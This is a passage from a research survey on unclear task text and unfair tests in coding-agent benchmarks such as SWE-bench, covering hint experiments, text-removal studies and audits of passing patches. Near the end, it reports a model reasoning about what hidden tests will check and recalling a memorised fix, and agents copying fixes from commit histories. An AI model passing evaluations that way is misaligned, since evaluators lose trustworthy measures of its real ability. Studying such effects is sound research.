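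*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* includes a harder test of SPICE, though its authors were promoting a competing tool. They ran SPICE with three different language models on 300 Python issues. All three annotators had judged 18 of these issues underspecified and the other 282 clear. The published scores are enough to calculate how many issues SPICE flagged in each group.

| Model inside SPICE | Underspecified issues flagged, of 18 | Clear issues flagged, of 282 | Share of all 300 flagged |
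|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 | 21 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 | 55 | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18 | 81 | 33% |

Depending on the model, the same tool, with the same instructions and issues, could support a claim that one issue in eight is underspecified or that one in three is. The annotators found 6%. Even with the most cautious of the three models, most of the flags were wrong by the annotators' standard. When underspecified issues are rare, a judge that wrongly flags even a small share of clear issues will report far too many as underspecified. The two judges of overspecified tests have the same problem, but less severely, because unfair tests are more common than unclear issues and those judges had a low rate of wrong flags on the tasks where it could be measured.

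A broader automated audit gives a rate that looks comparable but covers many more kinds of fault. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks in many fields. Among 5,041 coding tasks, it found major faults in 14.1% and only minor ones in another 14.2%. These figures combine unclear instructions, broken software environments and all grading errors, including weak tests, with no separate rate for overspecified tests. The audit flagged both pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without looking at their pull requests. When the auditor could also read records of agents' attempts, it found more major faults, and on average its first pass had caught only about half of them.

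### Gaps in tasks written from scratch

Many of the faults in SWE-bench arise because its tasks reuse issues and pull requests that were not written to match each other. Datacurve avoided this in its DeepSWE benchmark by writing all 113 tasks from scratch, along with tests meant to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour. If mismatched issues and pull requests were the only source of underspecified text, DeepSWE should have very little of it.

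*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks (25.7%). Its tool, TestJack, examines patches that have already passed. An agent lists what the task text requires, looks for a requirement that a patch may violate, and writes a new test for it. It keeps the test only if the reference solution passes and the patch fails. Another agent then checks whether the task text requires the tested behaviour.

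When the text states the requirement, Yao and colleagues count the patch as wrong. In their most thorough analysis, they rejected 43.5% of DeepSWE's passing patches, so its tests are often weak. When the text only implies the requirement, they use other models' behaviour to decide whether a reader could have known about it. A model "skips" a requirement if most of its passing patches for the task fail the new test. If more than half of the models skip it, Yao and colleagues blame the prompt and do not count the failure against the patch. A task with even one such requirement counts as underspecified.

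In one example, the task adds a flag named `is_following_end` to a scrolling log display. The task description explains how new lines should behave while automatic scrolling is on, but doesn't define the flag for when it is off. The reference solution sets the flag to false when automatic scrolling is off, but in all 30 passing patches that TestJack examined, the flag is true whenever the view is at the end. In another example, a monitoring program declares a service recovered after two successful checks in a row. The reference solution resets its count of successes before reporting the recovery, so it reports a count of 0, while all seven passing patches report 2.

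DeepSWE's own tests accept either answer, so these gaps don't lower agents' scores, and a search for overspecified tests would miss them. The 25.7% is therefore close to the 23% of Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, but it measures something different.

It is less certain whether the examples show true ambiguity, since every patch followed the same reading of the text and only the reference solution followed another. The text's author may have meant something other than what it suggests. Or the author may have had no view on what the counter should show after a recovery, and the 0 may be an accident of where the reset happens in the code. In that case, the text isn't missing any intended requirement.

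Yao and colleagues give further reasons why models might skip a clear requirement. Training does not reward behaviour that no test checks, and many agents are instructed to change as little as possible. Several models may also misread the requirement in the same way. The opposite mistake is possible too, because the rule treats a requirement as clear when most models meet it, even if they do so out of habit. The vote can include very few models, because only those that passed the task are counted.

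The rule also finds similar gaps in two other benchmarks with purpose-written tasks, affecting 3 of 13 tasks from SkillsBench and both tasks examined from SWE-Marathon. These samples are too small to give a rate. The DeepSWE figure also depends on how long TestJack searches. Yao and colleagues allowed three rounds of auditing per task in this analysis. A longer search would probably label more tasks, since one ambiguous requirement is enough to label a task.

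## Experiments that add or remove information from the task text

Besides asking human or automated judges to assess a task, researchers can change its text, keep the repository and hidden tests the same, and run the same agent on both versions. If the agent resolves more tasks with the longer text, the added text probably helped. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide whether the original was vague.

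It is harder to tell why the words made a difference. In pylint-4551, for example, the tests import a function that the issue never mentions. Adding a sentence that gives the function's name, `get_annotation`, could turn a failure into a pass by supplying something that the tests need and the agent could not have known. Adding a sentence that explains how to read a type hint from the parsed code could do the same by solving part of the task for the agent.

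Adding the name shrinks *A*, the set of reasonable patches, so that a larger share of *A* lies in *P*, the set of patches that pass. Adding the explanation helps the agent find a patch in *A* without changing the set. A higher resolve rate is evidence that the original text was underspecified only if the added words shrank *A* so that a larger share of it lies in *P*.

### Telling agents the names that tests use

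*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* describes an attempt to add the names behind hidden naming contracts to the task text, and as little else as possible. Its DefUse rule selects new names that are defined in the code and used in the tests, or defined in the tests and used in the code. On 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, DefUse selects an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 for a rule modelled on the benchmark's own notes.

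A format called Declaration then gives the agent roughly what a programmer would see on the line that declares each name: the name, its kind (such as function or class), its file, whether that file is new and, for a function, its parameters. For the Ansible task about language settings, the agent learns that `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)` belongs in a new file called `locale.py`. The fullest hint for this task is 13 times as long and also names the shell command to run, the locales to prefer and the exception to raise.

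The main experiment used 68 Pro tasks with at least one DefUse name. Three models attempted each task once under each condition.

| What the agent learns about each name | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT 5.6 Luna | All three, of 204 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 (10.3%) | 2 (2.9%) | 38 (55.9%) | 47 |
| Name only | 15 (22.1%) | 7 (10.3%) | 37 (54.4%) | 59 |
| Declaration | 20 (29.4%) | 10 (14.7%) | 50 (73.5%) | 80 |
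| Declaration and a short description | 11 (16.2%) | 11 (16.2%) | 45 (66.2%) | 67 |
| Declaration and two descriptions | 19 (27.9%) | 16 (23.5%) | 39 (57.4%) | 74 |

Declarations raised every model's score. Names alone didn't raise Luna's, although the hidden tests use those names. Luna may have guessed them or found them in the issue, since DefUse doesn't check whether the issue gives a name. A name can also be insufficient, as with the Ansible tests, which import their function from a specific new file. An agent that knows the name but puts the function elsewhere still fails. Tests also depend on the file and the parameters, so the further gain from declarations seems to come more from clarifying the task than from helping with the solution.

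The size of the gain is uncertain because one attempt per task leaves a lot to chance. The paper gives two results for Luna without hints on the same 131 tasks, 77 resolved in one table and 85 in another. In the bottom row of the table above, agents had every declaration plus extra descriptions, yet Luna resolved only 39 tasks, one more than with no hints. If the declarations had supplied what was missing, adding descriptions should not have removed the gain. Either the descriptions made Luna perform worse, or a good part of the rise to 50 was luck.

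The effect was much smaller on three other Python benchmarks, where declarations raised the three models' combined total from 89 to 97 of 237 attempts on tasks with at least one DefUse name. On 29 Java tasks, DeepSeek's total rose from 5 to 10. Agents evidently pass many tests that rely on a new name without being told the name, so counting every task with such a test overstates how many tasks are unfair in practice.

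### How much the longer hints give away

The same paper tested rules that disclose more names. With the Declaration format on the 131 Pro tasks, DeepSeek resolved 11 tasks without hints, 17 with DefUse and 26 to 29 with the broader rules. By the paper's argument, the extra names aren't shared between code and tests, so revealing them can't correct a mismatch, yet they helped DeepSeek more than the DefUse names did. A list of the functions in the reference fix outlines its design, which seems to help a weaker model. Luna gained much less from the broader rules, going from 91 tasks with DefUse to between 92 and 95.

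Another experiment gave DeepSeek different combinations of hints about the DefUse names in the 68 tasks. After seeing the reference fix, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a short description of what each named item does and a longer one covering its behaviour, edge cases and anything the tests imply. DeepSeek's resolve rate rose to 42.6% with the names and both descriptions, and to 72.1% with the declarations and both descriptions. It reached 88.2% in a condition labelled only "Oracle Hint".

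The same model, given the same kinds of information about the same 68 tasks, resolved 72.1% in one experiment and 27.9% in another (bottom row of the table above). The paper warns that the two experiments rendered the hints differently, so readers should not compare their absolute rates. The 30-task gap makes it difficult to attribute any single figure to the content of the hints. The rise from 29.4% to 72.1% therefore does not measure the value of disclosed solutions.

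To measure disclosure more directly, Luna rated each part of the hints in the paper on three scales from 0 to 3. Necessity is the score already described for names. Disclosure is 0 for identity and calling details, 1 for observable behaviour, 2 for how the fix works, and 3 for a near copy of the solution. Guidance measures how far the text directs the agent's actions.

| Part of the hint | Necessity | Disclosure | Guidance |
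|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Name | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| File path | 1.19 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Short description | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Long description | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.68 |

The zeros are partly due to the judge's rubric, under which names, locations and calling details are not leakage. A parameter can still reveal a design decision. For instance, `preferences=None` suggests that callers may pass their own list of locales.

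The rubric also counts any statement of observable behaviour as disclosure, which is a more important problem here. A note that `nthroot_mod` must handle composite moduli would score 1, yet sympy-18199 is unfair because its text lacks that note. The long descriptions are about as hard to recover as the names, so the problem statements probably omit behaviour as well as names. Some of what the paper calls spoilers may be requirements that a fair task would include.

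The judge also rated descriptions inconsistently. Its three ratings of the same item were identical for 94% of parameter lists but only 41% to 42% of descriptions. The paper also tested whether the judge could tell which of 31 names already existed in the repository. It was correct on all 31 when given search results from the code, and on 18 without them.

Benchmark designers face this trade-off between clarity and disclosure whenever they edit a task. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) used an auditing agent to hide implementation hints that appeared in the descriptions of 56 of 202 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired flawed tasks and validated each repair by blind re-implementation. A passing patch written from the repaired text alone shows that at least one reasonable reading leads to success, though other readings might still fail. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) treats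 an original issue and a curated specification as different test conditions and asks benchmarks to report where added requirements came from. A high score on SWE-bench Pro with its added requirements therefore doesn't show that the original issues would have been enough.

### Removing parts of a bug report

Other researchers start with a fuller text and remove one kind of information at a time. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) labelled every passage in the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. They classed 441 issues as bug reports, 65 of which contained all the kinds of information they wanted to test. They made eight versions of each of these 65 reports, including one with only the irrelevant text removed, and checked by hand that the edited text still made sense. Three models (GPT-5-mini, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) attempted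 every version three times, making 4,680 runs in total.

The results are odds ratios relative to the cleaned version. The last column converts each ratio into the chance of success on a task that an agent would resolve half the time with the cleaned version.

| Information removed | Odds ratio (95% interval) | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1.15 (0.78 to 1.72) | 53% |
| Observed behaviour | 0.87 (0.59 to 1.29) | 47% |
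| Expected behaviour and reproduction steps | 0.82 (0.56 to 1.21) | 45% |
| Location of the bug | 0.78 (0.53 to 1.14) | 44% |
| Suggested fixes | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.95) | 39% |
| Location and suggested fixes | 0.42 (0.29 to 0.61) | 30% |
| Everything except summary and observed behaviour | 0.38 (0.27 to 0.56) | 28% |

The odds of success fell most when the task text lost its information on where to work and what to change. The description of expected behaviour comes closest to defining a correct result, but removing it along with the reproduction steps had no significant effect. Removing both barely changed the odds even when the location and suggested fixes were already gone. One likely reason is that a bug description usually implies the right behaviour. For example, a report that a function crashes on valid input implies that the function should accept that input without crashing.

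So removing information from the task text can make agents perform much worse, even when that information was never part of the specification. Some suggested fixes specify a detail that the tests depend on, such as the type of a warning, but the experiment doesn't separate these from suggestions that only save the agent effort.

Across all of Bruno and colleagues' runs, 820 of the 3,068 failures (27%) occurred because the agent reached its 75-step limit. A file name in the issue can prevent such a failure by saving the agent steps, without changing which patches are correct.

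The small effect of removing expected behaviour may not hold for other tasks. Reports that contain every kind of information are unusual, the intervals are wide, and OpenAI's annotators had already removed the issues they found vague. Models may also remember fixes from Verified. In a separate analysis of all 441 bug reports, issues that referred to external material had about half the odds of success. Bruno and colleagues suggest that part of the necessary context is missing from the text of such issues, but the analysis only measured an association.

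Khatib, Mathews and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, changed the text of SWE-bench Pro tasks in 17 ways and tested two models, Qwen and Gemma. Both models depended on location cues, as expected from the results on Verified, but also on expected behaviour. Pro's tasks involve larger code changes, so the correct result is probably harder to infer from a description of the fault. When information was missing, Qwen searched more widely and could run out of turns, while Gemma settled early on a plausible interpretation. Only Gemma's failure looks like an agent choosing a different member of *A*.

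Vaughan (2026) gives effect sizes for 283 tasks in a second-hand summary, a blog post also called *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*. Removing Pro's added requirements had the largest effect, lowering the solve rate by 64.6 percentage points for Qwen and 55.4 for Gemma. Removing file references lowered it by 39.5 and 28.6 points, respectively. If these figures are right, Pro's original problem statements left out a lot of information that agents needed.

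But removing only the section headings, which took away no information, lowered Qwen's solve rate by 30.4 points and Gemma's by 9.6. Vaughan also reports a 100% solve rate for the full text, which suggests that the comparison includes only tasks each model had already solved. A model would fail some of those tasks if it tried the same text again, so part of every drop may be unrelated to the change in the text. The drops of 64.6 and 55.4 points are best read as upper limits on the effect of missing requirements, and those requirements include some implementation detail that no test checks.

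### Shortened issues and simulated users

If missing information causes a failure, supplying that information on request should repair it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested this on the 500 issues in Verified. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each issue that kept its specific terms but dropped much of the detail. Six models then worked in three conditions: with the full issue, the shortened issue, or the shortened issue and a simulated user. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, had the full issue, knew which files needed to change, and could answer only from that information.

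Every model resolved the fewest tasks with the shortened issue, more when it could ask questions, and the most with the full issue. Asking questions raised the resolve rate by up to 74% relative to the shortened issue alone. After asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. A breakdown in the paper implies that Sonnet 4 resolved about 62% of the tasks after asking, which puts its score on full issues near 69%. The same calculation for Deepseek-v2 gives 7% after asking and 12% on full issues.

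The simulated user also knew file locations, which complicates these results because the agent could find the right files by searching the code. Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of the tasks where it obtained file locations and 37.9% of the others. For Sonnet 4, the rates were 67.2% and 60.8%, and Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the locations than without them. The models chose when to ask, so these are not controlled comparisons, but they suggest that stronger models need less help finding files. For those models, a drop in the resolution rate when the text is shortened is better evidence that requirements are missing.

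In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed smaller pieces of text and classified each altered task by how agents behaved on it. Of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 417 had at least three evaluation tests. From these, they kept 100 that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts. Their pipeline used a language model to divide each task's text into segments and to estimate how important each segment was and how easily an agent could guess it. The pipeline then deleted one or two segments.

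The final set contains 100 altered texts from 75 tasks. The deletion was "outcome-critical" in 31 of them, meaning the trial agents always failed. Results varied in 34, and the agents always succeeded in the other 35. Pu and colleagues chose this mix, so the proportions don't show how often a missing passage matters. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

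| Model | Original text | With text removed | With text removed, and a user to ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 asked questions in most of its attempts and regained all the performance it had lost. This is good evidence that the deleted passages caused its failures, because the simulated user answered questions only about those passages. The other three models rarely asked, so their results are weak evidence of whether the information would have helped. Sonnet 4.5 did best without asking, and all four models still solved at least 69% of the altered tasks.

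The content of the deleted passages is just as important. People wrote Pro's requirements partly from its hidden tests, so deleting a requirement can leave the task as underspecified as the original issue, with tests that check for behavior the agent was never told about. Deleting a requirement can also remove an explanation that made the task easier, and a failed test looks the same in both cases.

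### How closely shortened text resembles an incomplete issue

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened issues with SWE-bench issues that annotators had marked as underspecified. The natural issues contained more code, error messages, file references, links and steps for reproducing the bug, as well as more half-finished, conversational sentences. The shortened issues lacked many of the concrete details that real reporters tend to include even when their request is unclear.

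This fits scikit-learn-14520 and sympy-18199. Both issues give the facts about the fault, but the first lacks a decision about `copy` and the second lacks a further request. A summary that keeps the request but drops the error message creates almost the opposite problem, which an agent can often solve by reproducing the error.

Artificial gaps may also be easier to notice. When the models were asked to distinguish full issues from shortened ones, Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time and Sonnet 3.5 84%, while the other four did much worse. These two scores may partly reflect how different a summary looks from an ordinary issue. Pu and colleagues found that vague replacements such as "the file" could be harder for agents than deletions, because the agents made confident but wrong assumptions. Their published SWE-bench Pro tasks use only deletions and exclude texts that allow several valid interpretations,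 which is the kind of gap that makes an issue underspecified in the sense used here.

A simulated user can supply information that someone deleted from the task text, but it cannot answer a question that the reporter never considered or that the maintainers had not yet settled. Both experiments therefore represent a requester who knew the answer and left it out, unlike the person who reported the `copy` problem.

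Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not use naturally underspecified issues because these have no verified complete version for comparison. Project records could supply a complete version for at least a few tasks, such as sympy-20916, where the missing code is in a later comment. Running agents with and without that comment would measure the effect of a real gap, with the missing information given in the requester's own words.

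## How agents pass tasks whose text leaves the answer open

When Pu and colleagues deleted passages from SWE-bench Pro tasks, each of the four models they tested still solved at least 69% of the tasks. From results like this, a reader could object to much of the evidence so far, arguing that if agents pass the hidden tests, the text they received must have been sufficient, whatever annotators think of it.

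A pass shows only that the tests accept one patch, not whether other reasonable patches would also pass. How much we can learn from it about the issue description depends on where the agent got the detail that the tests required.

### Four routes to a pass

An agent may infer the missing detail from the repository, as it could with the warning type and version numbers in scikit-learn-14520. Its success is then good evidence that the text and the code together were enough to determine it.

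An agent may also make the choice out of a habit its model learned from public code, and the patch passes if the original developer had the same habit. This probably explains the few tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged although nearly all leading agents pass them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* acknowledges that such tasks may still have reasonable alternative solutions, even though agents pass them.

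A task description doesn't need to specify a choice that every competent developer would make the same way by default. But agreement among agents is weak evidence of what developers would do, because different models have probably learned from much of the same code.

An agent can also pass by chance. If it picked at random between `String` and `str` for the diagram in pylint-4551, it would be right half the time. With three attempts per task, as in Pu and colleagues' experiment, an agent guessing between two options would succeed at least once on seven tasks in eight.

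Finally, an agent may recall the answer from training. The fixes and their tests are public, so the model's training data may include them, along with later versions of the same project.

Only inference from the repository supports the claim that the supplied material fixed the behaviour.

### Memory of the published fix

OpenAI first suspected that its models had memorized answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". OpenAI says that the model showed knowledge of Django's release notes and correctly placed the parameter in version 4.1.

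This is strong evidence that the model relied on memory in one task, because it referred to a feature that the code it was given did not yet have. It is less clear how many of the other 30 passes came from memory, and some may have been good guesses. OpenAI doesn't describe the model's reasoning on those tasks or say how many tasks in total it had judged almost impossible.

The example also shows that a model can benefit from memory without having seen the benchmark. Release notes are ordinary documentation, and a developer who had used Django 4.1 would know about `edit_only` too. Removing copies of SWE-bench from the training data would not remove this knowledge.

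OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. Each model could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks, but the post doesn't give the number for each model.

According to OpenAI, models that have seen a problem are more likely to pass its underspecified tests. The `edit_only` example makes this plausible, but the post does not compare pass rates on remembered and unremembered tasks. A remembered fix also doesn't always supply details missing from the issue text. Gemini recalled a Django fix that changed the pattern for valid usernames, but the issue text it recalled already included the corrected pattern.

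For its Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), Anthropic screened its models' patches for memorisation. A Claude-based auditor compared each patch with the reference fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it, ignoring similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic also ran a simpler check for copied comments. It found signs of memorisation in Verified, Multilingual and Pro. In one problem, the model derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference fix and reproduced its exact helper functions.

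Anthropic then removed every problem on which at least one attempt looked memorised and rescored the models. At its reference threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The lead on the full Pro benchmark was 24.4 points, so Anthropic reasonably concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement.

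But memorisation can explain many of the passes on underspecified tasks even if it has only a small effect on the overall score. Anthropic says its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. The screen would also miss some of the most relevant cases, because a model that remembered only the name `edit_only` and wrote everything else itself would produce a patch with little copied code.

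### When ten programs agree

One pass might be luck, so one check is to ask the model for several solutions and see whether they agree. Some researchers take disagreement between a model's programs as a sign that the task description is ambiguous. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether agreement shows that a description is clear.

They used short Python problems with no repository. They tested each of the 378 simple problems in MBPP+ in an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version. They also used one underspecified version of HumanEval+ (164 problems) and one of LiveCodeBench (182 competition problems). The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B.

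In the main experiment, each model wrote up to ten programs for every description. Richter and Papadakis ran the programs on the benchmark's test inputs and treated two programs as equivalent if they gave the same output every time. They called it "semantic collapse" when all ten were equivalent. The collapse was "detrimental" if the shared behaviour was wrong according to the original benchmark, and "benign" if it was right.

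On the altered MBPP+ descriptions, all ten programs agreed for 50% to 73% of problems, depending on the model and the type of alteration. They were unanimously wrong for 23% to 55% of problems, compared with 10% to 16% on the original descriptions. The results for GPT-4.1-mini show how often unanimous answers were right. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Altered description | All ten agree | All agree and are wrong | All agree and are right |
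|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 27.3% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 7.4% |
| HumanEval+, underspecified | 76.2% | 11.0% | 65.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 53.3% | 31.9% | 21.4% |

The last column is the most relevant to the objection. For about a quarter of the ambiguous and incomplete MBPP+ problems, GPT-4.1-mini gave the intended answer ten times out of ten, although someone had rewritten the description to leave that answer open. With no repository to consult, the model must have relied on remaining clues in the text, its usual defaults or its memory of these well-known problems. Clues probably explain much of the high figure for HumanEval+, because its descriptions include example inputs and outputs.

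Problem 294 in the original MBPP asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes types such as integers, decimals and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests require the largest integer, so its programs agreed with each other and still failed. Repeating the request did not reveal the ambiguity because the model strongly favored one interpretation. If the test author had chosen the same interpretation, every program would have passed, but the description would have been just as unclear.

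Agreement can also disappear as more programs are sampled. If ten independent programs agree, there is 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of further programs would behave differently. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 agreeing programs. For Qwen3-32B on the ambiguous problems, the rate of full agreement fell from 73.0% with ten programs to 23.8% with 25.

On LiveCodeBench, making the descriptions underspecified hardly changed the rate of detrimental collapse, which suggests that the models often made the same mistake because the problems were hard, not because the text was unclear. Because the altered descriptions are artificial and the problems are much smaller than SWE-bench tasks, the study can't show how often coding agents agree on a real issue that leaves a choice open. It does show that a model can be consistent, and even consistently right, when the description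 allows other answers.

### Passes on tasks that reviewers called broken

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro lets us calculate a minimum for how often agents pass unfair tasks. Leaving aside weak tests, the agent-assisted review found about 170 broken tasks and the engineers' review found about 180, each just under a quarter of the public tasks.

The best pass rate OpenAI cites is 80.3%. Anthropic reports the same figure for Claude Mythos 5 in its June 2026 system card, averaged over five trials. At that rate, a model fails about 144 tasks. Even if every failure were on a broken task, the model would still pass 26 of the 170 or 36 of the 180.

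These minimums assume that the model never fails a sound task. The table shows how the estimates change if it fails some of them.

| Failure rate on the other tasks | Broken tasks passed, agent-assisted review | Broken tasks passed, engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 of 170 (15%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |
| 5% | 54 of 170 (32%) | 64 of 180 (35%) |
| 10% | 82 of 170 (48%) | 91 of 180 (51%) |

So the best model may well pass a third or more of the tasks that reviewers called broken for reasons other than weak tests.

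Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores 95.5% on Verified, which means it fails about 22 of the 500 tasks in an average run. Even if all of those failures were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had judged extremely difficult or impossible, Mythos 5 would still pass about 60 of the 82, or nearly three quarters.

Reviewers may have been too strict, faulting descriptions for missing details that the agent then found in the repository. This is more likely for the engineers' verdicts on Pro than for the agent-assisted ones, because the reviewing agents could consult each task's repository. The verdicts may also be right. In that case, an agent can still pass because an overly strict test may reject some reasonable patches but accept the one that models usually write, or because the model makes a lucky guess.

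Agents may also pass these tasks by remembering the fixes. OpenAI found that models remembered Pro much less than Verified, and none of the models it probed could reproduce a complete reference fix from Pro. The much higher minimum for Verified is consistent with that difference, but it could also arise because Pro's tasks are larger and leave more details to guess. Mythos 5 is newer than the models OpenAI probed, and its system card refers to the April screening rather than reporting a new one. Some agents have also copied fixes from the commit histories of Pro's projects, which has the same effect as remembering them.

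Anthropic's April screen removed between 58 and 110 Pro problems, more than enough to include the minimum of 26 or 36. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names the tasks on its list, so readers can't check whether the removed problems are mostly the same ones OpenAI judged broken.

### Telling the routes apart

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* proposes a more direct test for future work. Researchers would ask models to supply the details that an issue leaves out, with and without the repository, and compare models with different release dates. The table shows the results to expect for each route if agents used only that one.

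| Source of the detail | Without the repository | Model trained before the fix was published | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from the repository | Usually wrong | Usually right | Mostly agree |
| Shared default | Usually right | Usually right | Mostly agree |
| Chance | Sometimes right | Sometimes right | Vary |
| Memory | Usually right | Usually wrong | Mostly agree |

Results for individual tasks would help to rule out luck, but Anthropic reports only the averages. An agent choosing at random between two options would be right five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so if Mythos 5 passed a broken task in all five trials, luck probably wasn't the reason.

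Inference and memory are harder to separate, because the repository can trigger a model's memory. In django-14725, GPT-5.2 identified the code as a development version of Django 4.1 and used this to judge whether `edit_only` existed yet. It might not have recalled the parameter without the repository, and a test that withheld the repository would then have misclassified its memory as inference. Comparing models by release date is also imperfect, because older models are weaker and may fail to infer details that the code does settle.

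Researchers could avoid both problems by changing the convention. For example, they could edit scikit-learn's guide and existing code to use a different type of deprecation warning, then change the hidden test to match. An agent that reads the repository should follow the new convention, while one that relies on memory or habit would probably use the old warning and fail.

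## What reviewers can decide without the hidden tests

Hidden tests pass or fail a patch on every detail they check, even one that the agent could only have guessed or remembered. A person who reads the patch can instead say that the issue doesn't settle that detail. In text-only review, someone judges a patch from the task text and the repository, without the hidden tests or access to the person who wrote the issue. Several studies come close to this, although their reviewers usually had something extra, such as the reference fix or inside knowledge of the project.

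### Passing patches that behave differently

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three coding agents had used to resolve tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can break something that another file covers and still count as a success. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed the additional tests, not counting failures over coding conventions such as trailing whitespace. Running the projects' existing tests was enough to catch these patches, without a clearer issue description.

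The authors then built a tool called PatchDiff, which looks for differences in behaviour between a passing patch and the reference fix. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads both patches and the surrounding code and writes a test meant to pass with one and fail with the other. PatchDiff concentrates on functions that the project's own tests call directly, since developers probably have expectations about those. It runs each promising test 20 times with each patch to discard unreliable tests. It found a test that distinguished the patch from the reference fix for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and a stronger model might have found more.

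A patch can differ from the reference fix without being wrong, so Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand, using the issue, the repository, the reference fix and all the tests. One author judged the patches and discussed unclear cases with another. The last column of the table extrapolates their results to all 260 patches.

| Judgement | Patches inspected | Estimated share of all passing patches |
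|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 (28.6%) | 8% |
| Correct | 4 (5.2%) | 2% |
| Undecided | 51 (66.2%) | 20% |

The paper itself estimates that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong. That figure also counts 23 patches that failed the wider tests but that PatchDiff had not distinguished from the reference fix.

One of the wrong patches shows what a reviewer can learn from the repository. In sympy-22714, a user created a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 while sympy's automatic evaluation was off, and got an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. This removes the false error but also lets through points that do have imaginary coordinates. The issue doesn't require an error for those points, but the existing code clearly rejects them, so a reviewer has good grounds for calling the patch wrong.

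The agent's patch for matplotlib-25311 is one of the undecided ones. Saving a figure with Python's `pickle` module crashed because the figure's `canvas` object can't be saved. The patch sets `canvas` to `None` before saving and leaves it that way after loading, which Wang, Pradel and Liu describe as common practice. With the reference fix, the canvas is still available after loading. Someone who reloads a figure might well notice the difference, but the authors found nothing in the issue or the repository to show which behaviour the user wanted.

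If the 77 patches are typical, roughly one passing patch in five differs from the reference fix in a way that two researchers could not judge right or wrong, even with that fix in front of them. As with the gaps found in DeepSWE, the hidden tests accept all these patches, so the differences don't lower agents' scores.

The figure is not a rate of underspecified issues, though, because it counts patches rather than tasks, and a difference may involve an input nobody would use. The authors also weren't maintainers, who might have settled some of the 51 cases quickly. Still, all these tasks had passed OpenAI's screening for unclear text.

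Sometimes the reference fix looks worse than the agent's patch. In sympy-23262, both patches change how sympy writes a tuple as Python code, where a tuple with one element needs a trailing comma. The agent's patch adds the comma only when there is one element. The reference fix always adds it, so going by the code in the paper, an empty tuple would come out as `(,)`, which is not valid Python. A test whose expected answer came from the reference fix would reject the better patch.

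### New tests based on the reference fix

This risk matters when people try to repair weak tests by adding stricter ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write additional tests for all 500 tasks in Verified. The model first uses the issue, the reference fix and the original tests to write tests that cover more cases and more of the code around the fix. It then writes deliberately faulty patches that pass the existing tests, and new tests to catch them.

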